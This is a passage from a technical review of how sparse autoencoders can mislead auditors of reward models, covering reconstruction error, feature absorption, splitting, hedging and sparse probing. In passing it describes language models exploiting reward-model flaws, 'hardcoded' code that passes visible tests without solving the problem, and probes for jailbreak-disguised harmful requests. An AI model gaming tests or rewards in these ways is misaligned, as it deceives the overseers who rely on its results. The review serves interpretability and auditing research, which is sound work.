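where $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives an FVU of 31% with 16,000 features, 25% with 131,000 and 22% with a million. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone measured. It is also higher than the constant nonlinear error, which implies that some linearly predictable error would remain even in a very large dictionary.

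Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features for rare concepts last. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A reward model's preference about something unusual, such as a particular kind of unsafe medical advice, could be missing from an SAE's features for the same reason.

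A larger SAE also tends to fail on the same tokens as a smaller one. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a constant. An auditor could therefore use a small SAE, which takes less compute, to find the answers that a large one is likely to reconstruct badly, and read those answers directly.

### Training on narrower text

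Another way to capture missing concepts is to train the SAE on less varied text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity level and preserved more of the models' next-token predictions.

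The remaining error was smaller and a fixed matrix predicted less of it, so a larger share was nonlinear. One would expect this if the medical SAEs had learned concepts that Gemma Scope left in its error. The medical SAEs' features had descriptions such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", whereas several of the Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison responded to ordinary words such as "often" and "used".

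The comparison gives the medical SAEs an advantage because exam questions share a format, and an SAE can explain a good deal of variance by learning that format without learning any more medicine. The result is also weak evidence of how the medical SAEs would perform on other text.

For reward models, the natural equivalent is an SAE trained on preference pairs. Shi and colleagues' results support this, since their SAE identified safety-relevant pairs much better after training on preference data. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Refusal is one of the behaviours a reward model is most likely to judge, so an auditor using an SAE trained on pretraining text could miss the model's preference for refusal.

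An SAE that reconstructs a reward model's activations well on the preference data may do worse on the answers a language model produces during training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a language model's usual ones activate more SAE features and often have a larger reconstruction error. A language model trained against a reward model can drift towards unusual answers, especially if it learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model. The error may therefore be largest on the answers that an auditor most needs to explain.

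If a search finds no SAE feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept in the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a dictionary with several features for the style of refusals, such as apologies and polite hedging, but none that marked made-up answers. The SAE explained only half of the variance on each item, so the paper does not conclude that the model lacks a signal for made-up answers.

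### Structure that a sparse sum cannot express

Some of what a model represents may not correspond to single directions. Joshua Engels and co-authors found circular representations in Llama and Mistral models, in which a concept's value is a position around a circle rather than a strength along a line. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes another case, a curved representation of the number of characters in a piece of text.

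An SAE can approximate a circle with several features that each cover one arc. With eight features in evenly spaced directions and only one active at a time, the average error is 5% of the squared length. Sixteen features reduce this to 1.3% and thirty-two to 0.3%. A curve therefore uses up features, but a larger dictionary can remove the error that curvature alone causes, as the review also points out.

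Many reward models favour longer answers, so they plausibly represent answer length. If a model represented length along a curve, the SAE might divide it among features for short, medium and long answers. The SAE would then make small errors at lengths between these, which would matter only if the reward changed quickly with length.

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, and the review compares the results with those for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary reduced the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by about 16% for GPT-2 small but by less than 3% for the random data. A noise-like component would therefore be harder to remove by enlarging the dictionary, and would produce a floor much like the ones in their fitted curves.

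In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for another kind of structure in the error, information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis", and a sum of separate features could miss the difference. Claflin trained a small network to predict an SAE's error from the strengths of its features. One component of the network used a weighted sum of the strengths, and the other used products of pairs of them. The SAE came from a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B.

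The network reduced the error by 23%, but the weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of this improvement and the products for only 4.5%, or about 1% of the original error. Adding the weighted sum $\sum_i f_i\,u_i$ to the reconstruction has the same effect as changing each feature's direction from $d_i$ to $d_i + u_i$, which an SAE could represent. This part of the improvement therefore shows only that the original directions were a poor fit.

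The fit was probably poor because Claflin had trained the SAE with 1,024 active features per token but kept only the strongest 250 for this comparison. This raised the error from 0.14 to about 0.37. Much of what the network predicted was probably the contribution of the 774 omitted features.

When Claflin then trained the SAE and the network together, the products of features alone reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 8.6%, and all the added components combined reduced it by 51.9%. Interactions between features may therefore matter more for a model's output than for reconstruction. But Claflin trained on only 5 million tokens, so a better-trained SAE might have left less for the products to correct.

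### Whether the model uses the error

Later layers may not use the structure found in the error. Researchers can test whether they do by removing the error and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues did this while tracing how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, but removing the error terms between layers severely disrupted that behaviour.

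The review also reports that Anthropic researchers traced the paths of influence between features in an 18-layer model. Even with a dictionary of 10 million features spanning the layers, 39% of the weighted influence passed through error terms. This is a share of paths through the model, so it is not comparable with an FVU of 39%.

The damage may instead occur because later layers were trained on real activations, and a reconstruction without its error may differ from anything they normally receive. Restoring the error would then improve the model's behaviour by returning activations to their normal range, even if the error held no information about the task. The proportional repairs that Engels and colleagues found do not rule this out, because adding back either part of the error also brings the activation closer to its original value.

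An auditor could test why a reward model needs the reconstruction error by taking one answer's reconstruction at a middle layer and adding errors from unrelated answers, scaled to the right length. If this restored the original reward gap, the errors would be needed only to keep activations in a familiar range. If the gap returned only with each answer's own errors, they would contain specific information that affects the reward. This ambiguity doesn't arise at the final layer if the normalisation is held fixed, because a linear head responds to unusual activations in the same way as to any others.

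The part of an activation that matters for behaviour can also be small. The review reports an experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who divided each concept's representation into a part closely tied to the words the model might produce and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance. When the model was naming members of a category, replacing this part with another concept's put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%.

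### A probe with most of its score in the error

An appendix to Tiwari and colleagues' work on probes has the closest thing to a direct measurement on a reward-like signal. A probe is a set of weights that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect some property of the text. The probe in the appendix, from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) by Taufeeque and colleagues, detects a kind of cheating in code. It separates correct programs from "hardcoded" ones, which return the answers the visible tests expect without solving the problem, and so fail hidden tests.

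The probe reads layer 20 of the language model Qwen3-8B, for which Qwen-Scope provides an SAE. Since the probe is linear, its score divides exactly between the reconstruction and the error, as a reward does at the final layer:

| Source | Probe score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 3.84 | 100% |
| SAE reconstruction | 1.00 | 26% |
| Reconstruction error | 2.84 | 74% |

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a mask to select the features that best reproduced the probe's score, and removed the top 50. This reversed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when they applied it to the reconstructions. When they subtracted the same features from the original activations, which left the reconstruction error in place, only 2.1% of the predictions changed. Subtracting 100 features raised this to 4.5%, and subtracting still more brought it back to about 2%. The contrast was similar when they ranked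 the features by their alignment with the probe.

These features were almost irrelevant to the probe on real activations, but an auditor who worked only with reconstructions would have concluded that they drive its judgment. Tiwari and colleagues decided against interpreting the features further. They recommend checking that the reconstruction preserves a probe's signal before drawing causal conclusions from the features.

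The difference in reversals partly follows from the 26% figure, because a score of 1.00 is easier to reverse than one of 3.84. Removing features that contribute 1.5 units would lower the first to −0.5 but the second only to 2.34. The two results therefore should not count as independent evidence that the error holds the signal.

The 74% also appears to be a share of the probe's average score, whereas an auditor needs the error's share of the difference in score between hardcoded and correct code. If the error added 2.84 to every program's score, it would make up 74% of the average but none of that difference. Averaging the error's contribution separately for hardcoded and correct programs would show how much of the difference comes from the error.

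In the same work, the SAE did much better with the truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 features, chosen because both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to them, changed 12.1%, or two-thirds as many.

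Tiwari and colleagues left the error in place in this test too, so the features must have carried a substantial part of what the model used. They do not report how the truth probe's score splits between reconstruction and error, and one test measured the model's answers while the other measured the probe's predictions. Still, the contrast suggests that an auditor cannot assume that the error contains the same share of every signal, even with modern public SAEs at similar layers.

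### How far a probe resembles a reward head

The code probe computes a linear score, as a reward head does. It also makes a distinction that a good reward model should make, because rewarding hardcoded programs would teach a language model to cheat. The 74% figure for this probe shows that an error term can dominate a linear score of this kind.

The two differ in how they get their weights. Researchers usually fit a probe after the model is trained, so it has to use the signals already there. It can give a small signal a large weight if that signal is reliable. Suppose one signal differs by 2 units between hardcoded and correct code, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and another differs by only 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the groups twice as well but has less than 1% of the first's variance. A probe would give more weight to the second signal,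 while an SAE trained on reconstruction would lose it first.

A reward head and the model beneath it are normally trained together, which can strengthen the signals the head uses. The code probe therefore probably overstates the error's share at a reward model's final layer, although a reward model can also inherit faint signals that did not need strengthening during training.

Many different probes can also classify the same property equally well. Tiwari and colleagues tried logistic-regression versions of the truth probe with different penalties on large weights. All of them classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, but the most heavily penalised probe and the unpenalised one shared only about 4 of their 30 most aligned features. Probes that differ this much could have quite different fractions of their scores in the reconstruction error. A reward model with a single head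 computes its score with only one set of weights, so the fraction in the error does not depend on which probe is chosen.

Finally, the reconstructions may still contain the information even if they score low, because a new probe fitted to them might separate the two kinds of code well using other directions. Deshpande studied this kind of refitted readout. A new probe would help someone detect hardcoded programs, but it would not help an auditor of an existing reward model, whose head keeps its original weights.

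## How absorbed and split features hide a reward signal

An SAE can reconstruct a reward model's activations perfectly and still mislead an auditor, because it may divide the reward among its features differently from how the model divides it among concepts. In absorption, part of a general concept's effect on the reward moves to a feature with a different label. In splitting, the effect spreads over many features that each look unimportant.

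### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two concepts. An SAE with a separate feature for each has to activate both on "short". If the "short" feature also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word and get the same reconstruction. Training favours this version because it has fewer active features.

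Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that it lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $v_1$ be the direction of the general concept and $v_2$ that of the specific one, at right angles and each of length one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the specific feature absorbs. On a text with both concepts, the general feature has strength $1-\delta$, the specific feature has strength 1, and the specific feature's direction is $v_2 + \delta v_1$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

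$$(1-\delta)\,v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2$$

The average total strength, which early SAEs penalised, is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

In one simulation, the general concept appeared in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers the average number of active latents per activation from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE trained in the simulation did learn to absorb.

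*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the proof allows the absorbing feature's direction to be longer than 1. Most SAEs fix the length, but absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty, because the absorbing feature needs a strength of 1.41 on "short", compared with a total of 2 for separate features. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but silencing one feature lets another activate, which can lower the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a simulated TopK SAE.

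The word "short" always starts with S, but few concepts are nested this strictly. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was only partial. The general feature fired at a strength of 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1.00 when its concept appeared alone. An absorbed feature may therefore still fire, but more weakly.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a related shortcut pays, in which one feature for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. If $k$ members of the family are present, the shortcut saves $k-1$ active features but loses whatever distinguishes each member, at a cost of $\alpha^2$ in squared error apiece. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, the shortcut is cheaper when

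$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In simulations, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 settings. Families with similar members collapse first, so an SAE might merge two similar kinds of refusal even if a reward model scores them differently. Merging them at least increases the reconstruction error, whereas the absorption of "starts with S" by "short" leaves it unchanged.

### A reward example with no reconstruction error

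Suppose a reward model subtracts 2.0 from the score of any answer that makes an unhedged medical claim, and mentioning ibuprofen does not itself change the score. In the SAE's training text, every mention of ibuprofen comes with such a claim. The table shows what each feature contributes to the score, with and without absorption.

| Answer | Dictionary | "Unhedged medical claim" | "Ibuprofen" | Total |
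|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged claim about ibuprofen | No absorption | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Unhedged claim about ibuprofen | Absorption | silent | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Unhedged claim about vitamins | Either | −2.0 | silent | −2.0 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so it accounts for none of the reward gap, and a replacement test detects no problem. The label "ibuprofen" also looks right, because the feature fires only on passages that mention ibuprofen. An auditor would conclude that the reward model penalizes mentions of ibuprofen.

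A developer who acted on this conclusion could do harm. Switching off the ibuprofen feature would remove the penalty for reckless advice about ibuprofen. If the developer switched off the general feature to try to remove the whole preference, that penalty would remain.

Absorption also makes the general preference look weaker. If ibuprofen appears in 10% of unhedged medical claims, the general feature's average contribution on such claims shrinks from −2.0 to −1.8. If features for many drugs together absorb 70% of the cases, it shrinks to −0.6.

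The problem becomes visible on text that contains only one of the two concepts. For example, the reward model does not penalise a carefully hedged answer about ibuprofen, but the ibuprofen feature still fires and contributes −2.0, so the reconstruction error has to contribute +2.0 to bring the total to zero. An SAE can therefore have no error on its training text and a large error on the answers that would reveal the mislabelling.

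### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption with a spelling task because the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. However, it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

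Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the probe's direction from the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model was therefore using a feature labeled only as the word "short" to identify the first letter.

To turn such cases into a rate, they first identified the main features for each letter, allowing for several if the letter had split. They then collected words on which all of these features were silent although the probe gave the right letter. Such a word counts as absorbed if one other feature affects the model's answer clearly more than the rest and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

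$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words whose letter the probe identifies correctly}}$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. At a rate of 0.35, the features for a letter miss about a third of the words in which a simple probe can detect that letter, and another feature represents it instead.

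The true rate is probably higher, because the test doesn't count cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed concept. But the test depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they gave no estimate of false positives. The test also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token, so changing the original token has little effect.

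SAEBench avoids this last problem by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of removing features from the model (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). This works at any layer, but it means the two tests' rates are not directly comparable.

Nobody appears to have published an absorption rate for a reward model. The spelling rates are a poor substitute because a word's first letter never changes, while ibuprofen can appear in careful or careless answers. Partial absorption may therefore be more common for the concepts that a reward model judges. Some of those concepts do always imply others, though. For example, an answer that ends with a list of references always cites sources, so a feature for reference lists could absorb a reward for citing sources.

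### Splitting a preference into small pieces

In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a pressure towards features that never fire together. On this account, absorption is a kind of splitting in which the general feature remains and covers whatever the narrower ones leave out.

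Some splits are easy to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found separate Gemma Scope features for words starting with capital L and lowercase l, and an auditor who saw both labels would understand them. Other splits are hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, in which information about a name's position was spread over at least ten features. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

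Makelov and colleagues also showed that an SAE can split a concept even when the data contain no finer distinctions. They generated data from two clusters and compared the best dictionary of two features with a random dictionary of 1,000. The random dictionary had a lower combined loss from reconstruction error and sparsity over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Finding twenty narrow features in a reward model's SAE is therefore weak evidence that the reward model makes twenty distinctions.

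Splitting hides a preference when an auditor ranks features by their average effect. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1.2 from the score of answers that flatter the user, and the SAE divides flattery among 24 features, each of which fires on one in 24 flattering answers. Each feature contributes −1.2 when it fires, but its average over all flattering answers is −1.2/24, or −0.05. If the auditor only flags features whose average effect is larger than 0.1 in size, they miss all 24. If only one answer in ten is flattering, each feature's average over all answers is −0.005.

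Shi and colleagues' ranking dilutes split concepts in the same way because it depends on how much features fire. Ranking by reward alignment avoids this because it ignores how often a feature fires. But it also gives high ranks to features that almost never fire, and these could crowd out the important ones.

A compromise is to rank features by their root-mean-square contribution, which is the square root of the average squared contribution. For the flattery features this is $1.2/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.24, well above the cut-off. But squaring only slows the dilution, and with 200 features the figure would fall to 0.08.

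### Whether any dictionary size is right

Large dictionaries split concepts and small ones omit them, so Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a size in between that does neither. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they studied SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

They first moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features unlike any it already had tended to improve its reconstructions, because they added information it had been missing. Features similar to existing ones tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. A larger SAE therefore contains both new concepts and different versions of old ones.

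They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, to see whether those features were combinations of something simpler. This "meta-SAE" explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four of its own entries per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of such entries to the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

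A feature that combines two properties can hide preferences that cancel. Suppose a reward model adds 1 unit for citing sources and subtracts 1 for excessive length. A single feature for long answers with citations would contribute nothing to the score, so an auditor would miss both preferences.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic features and that researchers should choose a size for each task. Their evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations is weaker than their evidence that small ones are incomplete, because they applied the meta-SAE only to directions and did not test whether the language model uses the simpler parts.

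Newer results are more encouraging for large SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if activations are sparse sums of basic concepts, larger SAEs should recover more of those concepts, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE.

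Peng and colleagues also studied three hierarchies, covering word prefixes, places and species. At every level of each hierarchy, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some general concepts that disappeared at medium sizes came back at larger ones. The researchers stress that this depends on choosing a suitable number of active features.

If reward models behave in the same way, a very large dictionary might restore a general "flattery" feature that a medium one had split. But an auditor would have to check which texts the restored feature fires on as well as its direction, because in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, absorption changes only which texts the general feature fires on and leaves its direction unchanged.

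### Merged concepts in small dictionaries

Choosing a small dictionary to avoid absorption creates a different problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has room for only one of two correlated concepts, it mixes some of the other into the same feature. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure towards sparsity, hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, which is lower when the SAE represents both concepts imperfectly than when it represents one well and ignores the other.

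In the simplest simulation, an SAE had a single feature for two concepts, and the second concept appeared only when the first did. The feature learned the first concept plus about a quarter as much of the second. When the two concepts tended not to appear together, the feature learned a negative amount of the second.

Hedging can make a reward model appear to have a preference it lacks. Suppose a reward model adds 2 units for refusing and nothing for apologising, and refusals always come with apologies. If a feature for apologies includes a quarter as much of the refusal direction as of the apology direction, it would contribute about 0.5 to an answer that apologises without refusing, and the reconstruction error would cancel this with −0.5. On a real refusal, the feature would contribute about 0.6 of the 2 units and the error would contribute the other 1.4. Unlike absorption, hedging shows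 up in the error's share of the reward.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new features to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old feature had been mixing in a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new one's. For Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 features and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older feature for the HTML attribute that links to them.

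### Matryoshka SAEs and their costs

The best-measured remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced. It trains several nested dictionaries at once, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

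where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. In their main experiment $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later, the general feature can't go silent on "short" without harming the smallest reconstruction. Two features that enter at the same level can still absorb from each other.

Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 40 active features per token:

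| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction worsened, with FVU rising from 28% to 30%, although the damage to the language model's predictions was about the same when more features were active. Training took about 50% longer. This looks like a good trade for an auditor, unless the additional error lies along the reward direction. The Llama Scope SAEs that Sun and colleagues used on reward models date from 2024, before Bussmann and colleagues published these results.

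The smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a simulation with one general concept and three specific ones, the SAE recovered the true concepts almost perfectly when the inner dictionary had a weight of 0.25.

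On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and on finding known concepts with few features, while absorption stayed low. It also did better on targeted probe perturbation, but in a later audit Chanin found that test unreliable. They do not expect one weight to suit every concept, so some absorption and hedging will remain.

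Other remedies change the objective or the structure of the dictionary. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty when several features represent the same concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a hierarchy of features and again measures absorption on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of concepts, which are closer to what a reward model judges than spelling is. It counts a case as full absorption when the main features are inactive and another feature supplies at least 40% of the concept.

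### Detecting splitting by grouping features

An auditor can undo splitting by grouping related features and adding up their contributions, but the result depends on how relatedness is measured. Features can be grouped because they point in similar directions or because they fire on the same texts (co-activation). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that these measures can disagree completely even when reconstruction is perfect. Features with identical directions may never fire together, and features at right angles may always do so.

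The 24 flattery features are an example of the first kind. They never fire on the same answer, so grouping by co-activation leaves them in separate groups. If they share a direction, grouping by direction puts them together, and their contributions add up to −1.2. Riggs and Brinkmann found clusters of web-address and repetition features that roughly shared a direction.

Grouping features by their effect on the reward would not help either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, for a linear output, the similarity of two features' effects equals their co-activation times the cosine between their directions after the output layer transforms them. A reward head turns each direction into a single number, so this cosine can only be 1 or −1. The similarity is therefore just the co-activation with a plus or minus sign, and it is zero for features that never fire together.

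Grouping features by direction requires a similarity threshold, and the right one varies. To count two features as similar, Leask and colleagues required a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 but only 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Neither threshold would have linked "short" to "starts with S", since the cosine between the "short" feature and the probe was 0.12. A threshold low enough to catch such cases would probably also group many unrelated features.

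Once an auditor has a group, the next step is to remove all of its features together (ablation). Removing them one at a time can miss a preference that the remaining features still encode, except at the final layer, where contributions add up. Removing random groups that fire equally often would show how much of the change is specific to the concept.

### Detecting absorption with a probe

Absorption requires a different check, because the general feature and the one that absorbs it may not fire together or point in similar directions. Barez and colleagues describe the usual approach. Researchers train a linear probe for the general concept, then look for texts on which the probe responds strongly but the general feature does not. If another feature is active on those texts and points partly along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept.

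To see how much of the concept each feature carries, an auditor can use a measure that Chanin and colleagues proposed as an alternative to ablation. With $p$ the probe's direction and $h$ the activation, feature $i$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_i\,(p^\top d_i)}{p^\top h}$$

On the unhedged answer about ibuprofen, the "unhedged medical claim" feature has a share of 0 and the "ibuprofen" feature has a share of 1. From these shares, the auditor can attribute the −2.0 to the claim. The measure also works when the general feature fires weakly or when the absorbed concept is spread across several features.

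The auditor needs labelled examples of the concept to train the probe, so they can use this check to correct a misleading label or confirm a suspicion, but not to discover a preference that nobody thought to look for. The examples also have to vary in subject. If every unhedged claim in them mentions ibuprofen, the probe will learn to detect ibuprofen as well.

A second SAE can help estimate how much of a feature has been lost. Suvorikova and colleagues match the features of two SAEs by dividing each feature's average squared strength among its closest counterparts in the other SAE. In an idealised case where one SAE keeps the general feature intact and another feature absorbs 10% of it in the other SAE, the matching assigns exactly 10% to that feature. The estimate is less exact in a full dictionary, where thousands of features can be matched to the same counterparts.

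The easiest way to test a single suspicious label doesn't require an SAE. If the label says that the reward model penalizes mentions of ibuprofen, an auditor can replace "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" in the same unhedged answer and score it again. In the worked example, the score stays at −2.0, which rules out a penalty for ibuprofen. Keeping "ibuprofen" and adding suitable hedging raises the score to 0, which shows that the model penalizes the lack of hedging.

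## Predictors and reward models trained on sparse features alone

Researchers can also find out what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses by training a new predictor on its features. They train a second predictor on the raw activations for the same task and compare the two predictors' accuracy on new examples. If the one trained on features is less accurate, the features may lack information relevant to the task. In an early example presented at NeurIPS 2024, Luke Marks and colleagues trained probes on sparse features to estimate the feedback signal inside language models fine-tuned on human feedback. Researchers have since trained whole reward models whose scores depend only on features.

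### What a difference in accuracy means

An SAE's features are a function of the activation, $f = E(x)$, where $E$ is the encoder. Any predictor $g$ that reads features is therefore also a predictor that reads activations, because it computes $g(E(x))$. With unlimited data and no restriction on the kind of predictor,

$$\max_g A\big(g(x)\big) \;\ge\; \max_g A\big(g(E(x))\big)$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Real predictors have limited data and usually a simple form, so their results also depend on how easy the information is to learn. If the predictor that reads features wins, the explanation must be that features are easier to learn from, since they can't contain more information than the activation.

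A tie can also mislead, because a new predictor may rely on a substitute for the original model's signal. Suppose a reward model scores code by a correctness signal that lies entirely in the reconstruction error. The dictionary has an "includes tests" feature, which the reward head ignores but which has a correlation of 0.95 with the correctness signal. The error's share of the reward gap is 100%. A new linear predictor that uses only the "includes tests" feature would account for 0.95², or about 90%, of the variance in the score, so the comparison would suggest a loss of about 10%. Unlike the original reward model, the new predictor would give high scores to wrong code that comes with tests.

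Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs protect refitted predictors of this kind, and the same limit applies to them.

### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded it with Gemma Scope SAEs. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these with probes trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

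They picked the best method for each task using validation data, so that test results couldn't influence the choice. They did this once with feature-based probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when these probes were excluded.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that features did not help on average when data was scarce, positive examples were rare or labels were wrong. They had expected features to help in harder conditions like these, where a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. Features often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability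 that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase.

Weak baselines can make features look better than they are. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for features on one dataset, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, features beat the raw-activation probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. The figure fell to 8.7% when they compared features with a raw-activation probe that also combined information from all tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers describe a pattern in which several early successes for SAEs disappeared once they tried hard to find a good alternative.

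These results do not measure how much information the SAE discarded. A probe limited to 128 features ignores thousands of others, and probes with more features did better. One reader of the post argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe on its features might do worse than one on raw activations, because a complex property may combine many basic concepts, and a probe on raw activations can add up any number of weak clues.

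A predictor trained on raw activations can also score higher than one trained on sparse features because it fits errors in the labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression on raw activations did. Preference data also contain wrong labels, so a reward head trained on raw activations could agree with the labels partly because it has learned their errors.

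### Harmful requests and personal data

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features generalise better on a safety task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set and included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its words.

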